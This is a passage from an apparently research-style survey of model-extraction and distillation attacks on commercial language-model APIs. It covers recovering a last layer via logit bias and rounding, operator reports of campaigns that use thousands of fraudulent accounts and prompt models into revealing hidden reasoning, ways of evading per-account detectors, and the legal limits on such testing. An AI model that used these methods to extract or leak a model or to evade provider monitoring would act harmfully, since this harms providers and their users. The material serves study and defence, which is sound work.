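The fact that the services were live explains at most part of the difference. The local target classified objects instead of faces, and plain extraction had more room for improvement on it. With 256 queries, plain extraction reached 35% fidelity on the local target but 69% on Microsoft's service. On Amazon's service, where plain extraction reached 41%, semi-supervised learning added 8 points.

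The local results also look noisy. With 512 queries, the plain attack scored 50.4%, 47.9% and 33.9% in the three comparisons that included it. A fairer check would use a local target trained on faces and several runs of each attack.

### The last layer of OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues tried to recover a model's exact parameters instead of copying its behaviour. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The hidden dimension, h, is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens.

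Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same h underlying lists. If h were 2, two independent answers would be enough to construct all the others. The extractor collects answers until new ones can be constructed from those already collected, and the number of independent answers is h. The same data gives the matrix up to an unknown h × h transformation.

OpenAI's API returned log probabilities only for the five most likely tokens, but customers could add a bias to any token's score. The researchers used this bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with a fixed reference token, and repeated the process until they had covered the vocabulary.

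"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports attacks on five OpenAI models, carried out with the company's permission. The researchers recovered the hidden dimension of all five, including 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. OpenAI confirmed the five values but asked the researchers not to publish those for the two GPT-3.5 models. They extracted the full output projection matrix only from ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, and estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 for one GPT-3.5 model and $8,000 for the other. One sentence in the paper describes the full extraction as working on all five models, but the results table marks it as not attempted on babbage-002 and the GPT-3.5 models, to protect their weights.

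The confirmation matters because the method can give a misleading answer. On five of six open models, the researchers' estimate differed from the documented dimension by at most one. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768. The researchers examined the model and found that it effectively uses only 757 dimensions. Outsiders could not have distinguished this from an error in the attack if the model had been closed.

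In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently developed a similar method and estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo has a hidden dimension of 4,096. OpenAI's confirmed figures are secret, so readers can't check this estimate.

Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's API could give different probabilities for the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They calculated that rotating among four such versions would raise the cost of mapping the model's full range of outputs from $512 to $2,724. A laboratory that runs one copy of a model on one machine could easily miss this added cost.

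### Interfaces since 2024

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. By July 2026, most commercial providers returned a log probability only for the token the model had produced and no longer accepted a logit bias, according to Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*.

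The change was not uniform. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's API as still offering a bias along with the top token's log probability. Some OpenRouter endpoints in Chauvin and colleagues' study also returned several log probabilities per token. Researchers planning a live test therefore need to check what their particular endpoint offers.

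The restrictions make this kind of extraction much harder. Ellis and colleagues developed a method that works with a single log probability per token and tested it on 32 open-source models. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average, and models with billions of parameters required more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens. In 2024, recovering the exact hidden dimension of a GPT-3.5 model cost $200 or $800.

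Hiding the probabilities but keeping the bias setting offers less protection. Carlini and colleagues could still recover the differences between scores by observing which token ranked first, but this took about 15 times as many queries per score. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) use rounding in the server's arithmetic to recover the actual scores. The attack takes at most 52 queries for a pair of tokens if the attacker knows the type of arithmetic and the range of possible scores. Chen and Gong tested recovery on 11 public models.

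None of these restrictions prevents an extractor from training a substitute on ordinary answers. Providers that sell text embeddings can't withhold them, because the embeddings are the product. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) trained substitutes for embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere for under $300 each. The queries cost $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for Cohere's, and most of the rest went on computing time. Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because it was based on a variant of BERT and the substitutes started from BERT.

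### What outsiders can't measure

Live tests reveal actual prices, rate limits and hidden processing, but usually leave out measurements that are routine in a laboratory. A provider's test set is private, so researchers have to measure accuracy on public data that may not resemble the service's normal inputs. Microsoft's measured accuracy of 35.1% may reflect the test faces, or how the researchers submitted them, more than the service's usual accuracy.

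Researchers also can't check whether the provider trained its model on the public images they use as queries or test images. If it did, both accuracy and fidelity could be misleading.

Researchers can detect a change to the model during the experiment by sending a few hundred fixed queries at the start, repeating them at regular intervals and comparing the answers. They should first measure how much the answers vary within a single day, because some services give different answers to identical queries. This check can't show what the provider changed.

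These tests provide almost no evidence about detection. OpenAI knew about Carlini and colleagues' attack in advance, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked only their own models. Correia-Silva and colleagues sent millions of unrelated photographs to a Microsoft service for analysing faces and reported no interruption, although image detectors are designed to catch this kind of traffic. Microsoft may have had no such detector in 2018, or it may have noticed the traffic and let it continue. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of language-model services and found that researchers had evaluated defences on production systems at less than half the rate of attacks.

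## What operators and practitioners report

An outsider who attacks a live service rarely learns whether the provider noticed. Providers have the logs, and in 2026 several published accounts of large campaigns to copy their language models. They call these campaigns distillation attacks and measure their size in exchanges, each a single query and its answer.

### Campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies, which together had over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

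Anthropic attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its public product plans, and the campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic expresses high confidence in all three attributions, but the post contains no logs that outsiders could check.

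The numbers were much larger by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven Chinese companies. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in 14 days to DeepSeek. Extraction may have grown, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding it.

Not all of these exchanges were training examples. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had over 3 million exchanges in ten days and used most of them to clean data it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as those of their own models. They also collected such exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

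Forwarded requests are hard to detect from queries alone, because real customers wrote them for their own purposes. Their content is ordinary, and they count as extraction only because of where the answers go. A company that buys transcripts doesn't have to send any queries.

### Accounts from OpenAI and Google

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect training data, according to Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes a later attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. The people behind it manipulated the models into revealing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database.

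Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports that the campaign began at low volume on July 1 and that OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern from more than 4,000 accounts on July 24 and 25. OpenAI's investigators then found a related group of more than 15,000 users, and the company had stopped their activity by July 28. OpenAI attributed a core group to people linked to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

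Asianet Newsable reported that by November, OpenAI was taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. These enforcement figures don't show how many separate companies or campaigns were behind the accounts.

Google has also reported extraction attempts. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all described campaigns by Chinese companies, and called Anthropic's report the most detailed of the three.

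### Traffic spread over many accounts

The reports give enough figures to calculate how much each account contributed on average.

| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, Claude | over 16 million | about 24,000 | not given | about 670 |
| Alibaba, Claude | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | busiest day | about 850 |
| Xiaomi, Claude | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 270 |
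| Moonshot's forwarded requests, Claude | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 56 |
| July campaign, OpenAI | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 2 days | about 4 |

PRADA and VarDetect need about 100 queries from one account, so an average account in the last row would not have given them enough data. Moonshot's accounts averaged fewer than six forwarded requests a day, fewer than many people send to a chatbot. Detecting campaigns like these requires combining data across accounts, as Khilar's detector does. Khilar's simulated extractors sent about 33 queries per account each week, which resembles these campaigns more closely than a single client sending thousands.

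The averages probably hide a lot of variation. They also leave out any other traffic from the same accounts, and some of these accounts belonged to resellers who served many customers. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction with unrelated requests, which makes a group of accounts harder to classify from its queries.

### Signals that the laboratory lacks

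Operators look at the content of queries. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt is unremarkable on its own, but it stands out when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Anthropic also uses classifiers to look for attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning.

Much of the other evidence comes from account details and traffic patterns rather than the queries themselves. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and had synchronized traffic. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a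 large company. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further indicators from the advisory, including round-the-clock use without human pauses and sudden changes in an account's identifying data. Anthropic sees the highest concentration of this abuse in new accounts.

Providers also share information with each other. OpenAI shared its findings on the July campaign through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry alliance, and with government bodies. Sharing may help providers detect a company that spreads its queries across several of them, since its activity may look unremarkable to each one alone.

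Most published detectors use only the queries, partly because public datasets have no payment records. Laboratory results therefore don't measure how well a provider's whole system works, and that system might catch campaigns that every published detector would miss. But many of a provider's additional signals identify shared or resold access, which isn't the same as extraction. Someone in a country without official access may use a reseller just to write code, and a company may run an automated service all night.

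In *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 collected complaints from people who said that OpenAI had suddenly closed their accounts in November 2026. Many had shared or resold access, but some said they had used their accounts only for themselves. Users guessed that OpenAI was acting against extraction, reselling or multiple accounts, but the cause is unconfirmed, and OpenAI had made no statement when the article appeared. People who complain online are a poor sample, so the article can't provide a false positive rate. It does suggest that an outside study of false alarms would have to measure the share of honest accounts that are wrongly closed.

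### How well the defences work

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that new defences reduced the data extractors collected by around 90% to 99%. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company limits the movement of reasoning data between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and bans or caps persistent offenders and charges them for blocked queries. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue.

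The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports the same reduction as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted, so the figure seems to concern hidden reasoning specifically. A substitute model can also learn from visible answers, and in OpenAI's transfer experiment these were the better training material for a model that had to keep its output short. A 99% fall in extracted reasoning therefore wouldn't necessarily make extraction 99% less useful.

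The classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%, but The Straits Times' report doesn't specify whether that is per request or per account. If it is per request, a customer who sends 10,000 legitimate requests could have up to ten blocked. If it is per account, a service with a million honest customers could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them.

Some of the extraction may have moved to other providers. IBTimes UK cites anonymous sources who said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot toward OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. No public technical evidence confirms this, but such a shift is a plausible response to restrictions, and one provider's figures couldn't show it.

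OpenAI tested its own defences by attacking its models with automated tools. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OKDIARIO reports that the test used six attacking models, which adapted to the target's responses.

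This is a controlled experiment on a model that OpenAI owns, so the number of attempts is known, unlike in field reports. But a low average success rate is less reassuring against an attacker who can test many methods and keep the best. Anthropic describes a company that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then used the few successful techniques in a larger campaign. If each technique had a 0.2% chance of success, about 24 would have worked.

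### What the counts leave out

The operators' reports are good evidence that large campaigns occur, especially because several providers describe similar behaviour. They can't be used to calculate a true positive rate, which also depends on how many campaigns the providers missed. For example, Anthropic's published figure of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba would be the same whether it had detected all of Alibaba's exchanges or only half of them.

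The counts could also be too high, because they depend on correct attribution and companies that extract data often share resellers. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who assigned a whole pool to one company could overstate that company's traffic.

A provider could estimate how many extraction campaigns it misses by planting test campaigns, without telling the detection team, and counting how many the team finds. It could also compare two detection methods that use different information. Suppose payment links flag 4,000 extraction accounts, query content flags 3,000, and 2,000 accounts appear on both lists. Payment links then flagged two-thirds of the accounts that query content flagged. If the methods are independent, payment links also flagged about two-thirds of all extraction accounts, so there are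 about 6,000 in total. The two lists contain 5,000 different accounts, so both methods missed about 1,000. The real number missed would probably be higher, because a careful extractor is likely to avoid both methods.

### Replies and the dispute over importance

None of the three companies accused in Anthropic's February report had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Z.ai didn't immediately respond to Reuters about the October claims. IBTimes UK reports that Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation.

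The US agencies' advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the core of their development strategy, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the scale of a campaign doesn't show how much the data improved a company's models. Measuring that would require a control like that of Yu and colleagues, who also trained the same model on its own outputs.

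In Anthropic's own research, distillation substantially improved models' coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. This makes it plausible that the Chinese companies benefited greatly, but their training methods and starting models may have differed from Anthropic's.

The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it says DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025. They can't have helped to train the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The error doesn't refute the general accusation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the details.

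Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by a developer of open models at the research institute Ai2, argues that distillation is standard across the industry and that using closed APIs for it has always been a grey area. The practice isn't limited to China, since Ai2 trained its own Olmo models partly on the outputs of closed models, and much of the training data for Nvidia's latest Nemotron models came from Chinese open-weight models. The argument doesn't address the narrower complaint about fraudulent accounts, which is separate from whether a company may train on outputs it obtained openly.

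CNAS (2026), a US think tank, treats distillation as one of three ways to catch up, alongside industrial espionage and gaining computing power. The providers have a stake in how important people think distillation is. In its February post, for example, Anthropic used the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

### What practitioners outside the large laboratories report

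*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who worked with AI in industry, about half of whom had models in production. The researchers recruited volunteers through personal contacts, social media and online communities. About three-quarters of the participants worked for companies headquartered in Europe or North America, and 70 left some questions unanswered.

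Extraction usually requires an outsider to submit queries and see the outputs, and 35.3% of participants allowed both. In roughly another 10% of cases, outsiders could see outputs but couldn't choose the inputs. Researchers have rarely studied extraction under that condition, although a company that buys other people's transcripts faces much the same limit.

Grosse and colleagues then compared the number of queries that practitioners allow with the number that 40 extraction papers used.

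| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Extraction papers that use this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The other 19.1% of participants gave no answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes an impractical number of queries, since 25 of the 40 papers fall in the two middle ranges, compared with only 12.2% of practitioners.

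That comparison overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a service with no limit. By the same figures, 28.9% of participants allow at least 100 queries, 24.1% at least 1,000 and 16.7% at least 100,000. An attack that needs 100,000 queries would therefore still be possible on more than half as many systems as one that needs 100. A per-account cap also offers less protection, since the campaigns against Anthropic and OpenAI used thousands of accounts.

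Experiments that give the extractor the target's own training data are less realistic. Outsiders had no access to the training data in 71.6% of cases, and it was public in only 6.6%. But about 17% of the participants who kept their training data closed had taken more than half of it from public sources. An extractor might be able to collect some of the same data without access to the company's copy.

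Many of the models also take smaller inputs than the usual laboratory targets. About 53% of participants worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 features, while a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers. The proofs for simple models may therefore be more relevant to these companies than the experiments on image networks. Equation solving needs 51 answers to extract a logistic regression with 50 features, which could fit within even a strict query limit. The survey didn't cover whether the models returned the confidence scores that this attack requires.

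Grosse and colleagues also asked participants how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers averaged 50, with quartiles around 25 and 75, and the researchers considered them too uninformative to analyse. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, 2022), an earlier survey of 139 practitioners, found that some had encountered real attacks, namely altered inputs that fool a model and tampering with training data. Extraction is easier to miss than either, because the target keeps working normally while someone else trains a copy.

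## Legal and ethical limits on testing live systems

A university group that copies a commercial model to study extraction may send the same queries as a company that copies it for profit. Providers' terms make almost no allowance for research, and the law makes only some. Contract, computer misuse, copyright and trade secret law all apply to such a test, and it can violate one without violating another, as when it breaches a contract but is not a crime.

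### What the providers' terms forbid

Anyone who opens an account agrees to a contract. By August 2023, OpenAI (2023) had banned business customers from "model extraction or stealing attacks." The May 2025 version of its Services Agreement bans reverse engineering and includes the same words in its definition of the term. The agreement in force in May 2026 took effect that January, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. A 2026 copy of OpenAI's agreement with US government customers has the same definition.

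The definition isn't entirely clear. It lists extraction attacks alongside decompiling, then adds any other attempt to discover the source code or underlying components. A lawyer could argue that it covers only attacks that reveal something inside the model, such as Carlini and colleagues' recovery of a layer, not training a substitute model on ordinary answers. OpenAI could reply that researchers call both model extraction. Relying on the narrow reading to justify an experiment would be risky.

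A separate clause prohibits customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products. It exempts models that classify or organize data, as long as the customer doesn't distribute or sell them. A laboratory could train a spam filter on labels from an OpenAI model, but it would lose the exemption if it published the filter's parameters. If the laboratory described the same work as an extraction attack and measured the filter's fidelity to the OpenAI model, the ban on reverse engineering might apply, even though the queries would be the same.

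OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals are stricter in one respect because they prohibit extracting outputs automatically. Even a script that collects harmless answers from ChatGPT breaks them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, have no exception for research on extraction.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from reverse engineering or duplicating the services, using them to train competing models without Anthropic's express approval, or helping anyone else do so. According to ConductAtlas, a newer usage policy, which took effect on November 12, 2026, more broadly prohibits customers from training any other AI model on Anthropic's outputs without prior authorization. A small substitute model that never leaves the laboratory would therefore need approval even though it doesn't compete with Anthropic.

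Anthropic's rules on using Claude for hacking allow security research when the researcher owns the system, has the owner's authorization, or is working within a bug bounty programme. This exception lets researchers use Claude to test their own servers, but it doesn't give them Anthropic's consent to attack Claude.

Google prohibits developers who use the Gemini API from trying to extract or replicate any part of the service, including the models and their data. ConductAtlas describes similar restrictions in its 2026 summary.

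| Service | Extraction | Training on outputs | Opening for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API and business | forbidden by name | no competing models | classifiers and similar models that stay in-house |
| OpenAI, individuals | no reverse engineering or automated collection | no competing models | none |
| Anthropic, API | no reverse engineering or duplication | no competing models, and since November 2026 no other models without authorization | Anthropic's approval |
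| Google, Gemini API | no extraction or replication | no competing models | none in these clauses |

### What a breach can cost

The most likely penalty is a closed account. Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the restrictions, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. If a department shares one account, colleagues who weren't involved in the experiment lose access too.

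The two companies' contracts differ more on damages. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, so a claim for breach against a laboratory that spent $300 on queries in that period would normally stop at $300. OpenAI's agreement also excludes lost profits and caps total liability, but the exclusion doesn't apply to a customer who breaks the usage restrictions, and the cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct. An extraction experiment is deliberate, so a researcher could face a much larger claim from OpenAI. Under both contracts, the provider can also ask for an order to stop the work.

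OpenAI's customers own their outputs, while Anthropic transfers its rights in outputs only to customers who comply with its terms. A laboratory that broke those terms might not be able to publish its dataset safely.

Courts may not enforce all of these restrictions. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that many of them are legally weak, because providers probably hold no copyright in most model outputs and US copyright law can override contracts that try to create a similar right. In 2024, a federal judge in California used similar reasoning to dismiss claims by the social network X against Bright Data, which had copied public posts.

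Other courts have enforced terms of use, so researchers who have ruled out a criminal charge still have to consider the contract. LinkedIn failed to persuade the Ninth Circuit that the company hiQ had probably broken computer-crime law by copying public profiles. But in November 2022 a district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment.

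### Computer misuse law

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Owners can also sue, usually by showing losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a Georgia police sergeant had not exceeded his authorized access by looking up a licence plate for money in a database he was allowed to use for work. The majority asked only whether that part of the computer was open to him, which it compared to a gate being either up or down, and treated his reason for looking as irrelevant.

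Under that test, a paying customer who sends queries and receives answers has authorized access, even if their purpose breaches the contract. But the Court did not decide whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized or whether a contract can too.

The legal risk rises once a provider has revoked a researcher's access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that violating a website's terms was not enough on its own for liability under the Act. But Power Ventures kept accessing Facebook after the company sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses, and the court found this later access unauthorized. A researcher who opened a new account after a ban to test whether the provider would notice would be in a similar position.

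In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who work in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use the results mainly to improve security or safety. Under the policy, prosecutors should also not bring charges based only on a breach of a website's terms of service.

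This policy helps researchers who study extraction, but it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and the department can change it. Extraction also may not always involve a "security flaw." A setting that reveals a model's parameters fits the term fairly well, but training a substitute on a model's ordinary answers exploits no mistake by the provider, because the service is meant to give answers.

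British law is stricter. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, people commit an offence if they cause a computer to perform any function in order to gain access that they know is unauthorized. Access is unauthorized if nobody entitled to control it has consented to access "of the kind in question." A subscription gives a customer consent to make ordinary queries, but a prosecutor could argue that that consent doesn't cover extraction that the contract forbids.

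*DPP v Lennon* (2006) gives some support to this argument. A teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer's server. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server normally consents to receiving email, but not to email sent to disrupt the system. The case is only a partial match, because an extraction run within the service's rate limits does not disrupt the system. But it does show that purpose can limit consent in a way that *Van Buren* mostly excludes.

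The 1990 Act has no public-interest defence for research, though security professionals have long asked for one. In December 2025, the security minister Dan Jarvis said that the government planned to protect researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. Like the US policy, a defence limited to finding vulnerabilities might cover parameter recovery but not the training of substitutes.

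### Copyright and technical barriers

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers requested an exemption for work on the trustworthiness of generative AI, such as tests for bias and harmful outputs. The Librarian refused the request, as the Register had advised.

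The Register accepted that the research was important but found that Section 1201 was not the main obstacle. Researchers had mostly described closed accounts, rate limits and restrictive terms, and an exemption would not remove any of these. The Register was also not convinced that merely sending prompts to a model circumvents anything.

The decision therefore gives researchers no protection, but its reasoning suggests that ordinary extraction queries don't break this law. It is less clear whether tricking a model into revealing reasoning that its provider deliberately hides would break it. An existing exemption for security research is of little use for testing a hosted model, because the researcher must have lawfully acquired the device or have permission from the computer's owner, which here is the provider or its cloud host.

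### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

A model's parameters can be a trade secret if their secrecy gives them value and the owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. US law prohibits acquiring a trade secret by "improper means," which include theft, bribery and misrepresentation. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 states that reverse engineering is not an improper means, so someone who buys a product and works out how it functions has generally not broken trade secret law.

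Whether reverse engineering a model is improper can depend on how the researcher gets access. A laboratory that queries the model under its own name has a much better argument than one that uses false identities, which are a form of misrepresentation. It is less settled whether a contractual ban alone makes reverse engineering improper.

The number of queries can also matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor hired someone who used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Although anyone could get a single quote, the Eleventh Circuit held that taking so many could amount to misappropriating the secret database behind them. In 2024, it upheld a judgment against the competitor.

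This clearly resembles extraction, but the bot copied part of the database itself, while a substitute model learns an approximation of the target and may contain none of its parameters. A court would have to decide whether the target's behaviour, which every customer can observe, is part of the secret.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 allows people to acquire a trade secret by observing, studying or testing a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession. If they rely on possession, they must have no valid legal duty that limits what they may learn from the product. The directive's introduction also treats reverse engineering as lawful unless a contract provides otherwise. Providers can therefore use their terms to argue that the permission doesn't apply.

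The EU's 2009 Software Directive is more permissive, because it voids contract terms that stop a lawful user from observing and testing how a program works. This is one reason OpenAI makes an exception for applicable law in its ban on reverse engineering, and why the choice of Irish law for its European customers could matter. But the right belongs to people who may use a copy of a program, and an API customer never receives a copy, so it isn't clear that the right applies.

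Oliynyk and colleagues also warn that an owner whose model leaks can no longer protect it by legal means. The owner could still sue whoever took it improperly, but the claim is fair with respect to everyone else once the parameters are public. Publishing an exact copy of a model could therefore do permanent damage that publishing only the copy's fidelity score would not.

### Ways to get permission

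Written consent from the provider deals with most of these problems. It authorizes the access, waives the relevant terms and shows that the researcher took nothing by deceit. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission for their attack and deleted the extracted data afterward.

A useful letter of consent should cover at least:

- the accounts, models and dates
- the query budget and the maximum rate
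- whether the researchers may try to evade detection
- what they may keep, and when they must delete the rest
- whether the provider can delay or edit the publication.

The last item matters for the science as well as the law, because a provider that can veto unfavourable results makes the published record look better than it should. A reasonable compromise is to give the provider time to fix a problem and let it remove secret values, but leave the conclusions to the researchers.

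The letter also has to come from someone with authority over the system. If researchers reach a model through a gateway such as OpenRouter, the gateway's consent doesn't bind the company that runs the model.

Bug bounty programmes give advance permission to anyone who follows their rules, but usually for a narrow range of work. Google's 2023 criteria for bugs in its AI products covered attacks that recover the exact architecture or parameters of a confidential model, but excluded attacks that recover them only approximately. The criteria could therefore cover an attack like that of Carlini and colleagues, but not a Knockoff Nets experiment.

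Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed two broader protections for researchers who act in good faith and follow a company's disclosure rules. Under a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue them. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to close their accounts for this research, and could, for example, let universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance. The technical safe harbour may matter more in practice, since a company can close an account without suing. It is also harder to offer, because a malicious extractor could claim to be a researcher.

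Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI had expanded its legal protection for researchers after seeing an early draft of their paper, to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research. In 2025, Longpre and a larger group proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems and a centre to send them to every affected company. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a safe-harbour statement for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorized.

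None of this settles whether safe harbours cover extraction research. Longpre and colleagues mainly wanted to protect people who look for harmful behaviour, whose work makes the product safer for its users. Extraction research threatens the provider's investment, so companies have less reason to invite it. Before relying on a safe harbour, a researcher should check that it mentions extraction or ask the provider.

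### Harm to the owner and to other people

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapted medical research ethics to computer and network research. It has four principles: respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and weighing it against the benefits), justice, and respect for law and the public interest. Under the report, researchers should also consider people who never took part in the study, such as the many other users of an API being tested.

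Extraction experiments on a live system usually do little direct harm to its owner. Most use a few hundred dollars' worth of queries or less, which the researchers pay for, and a substitute model takes away no customers if the researchers delete it. The harm grows if they release the substitute or a method that others can use immediately.

People disagree about how much weight the owner's objection deserves. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that critics called Anthropic hypocritical for complaining about distillation, since it had trained its own models on text scraped from the internet. Anthropic replied that distillation is legitimate when it follows the rules for licensed, open-source technology. Even if the critics are right, their argument doesn't excuse harm to other users, and a researcher can respect a company's terms without thinking the company deserves that respect.

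Other users can suffer in less obvious ways. Ten queries a second could slow down a small company's service, even though they would have no noticeable effect on a large provider. A test may also lead staff to investigate an attack that isn't real, or to tighten a detector so that it flags more honest customers. If researchers use stolen or rented accounts to make the test realistic, the owners may lose those accounts.

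A secret test can also contaminate the past traffic that a provider's detector uses as its reference. One research project is unlikely to add enough queries to matter at a large provider, but it could at a small one. Researchers can limit the damage by giving the provider their account names and the test dates afterward, so it can remove the queries from its records.

Telling everyone in advance would spoil a test of detection. Companies that hire people to attack their networks therefore tell only a few senior staff, who can stop the test and prevent a false emergency. The same arrangement would work for planted extraction campaigns.

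The principle of justice applies to the choice of target. A start-up with one model has more to lose from a public demonstration of an attack than a company with a hundred products, and it may have no security team to receive a warning. The start-up may also be easier to attack, but convenience is a poor reason to expose it to the risk.

### Real conversations as benign traffic

Detection experiments need benign queries, and the most realistic ones come from real people. The *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* benchmark draws on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of one million conversations with chatbots. It uses only the users' messages and collected no private data. Khilar used WildChat, whose creators offered people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations published.

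These collections are far better than secretly copied logs because users consented to publication, but problems remain. People who clicked on an agreement may have forgotten it by the time they pasted in a private letter. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024) found personal information in 48% of the WildChat translation requests they examined and 16% of the code-editing requests. Some of it belonged to other people, who had not consented.

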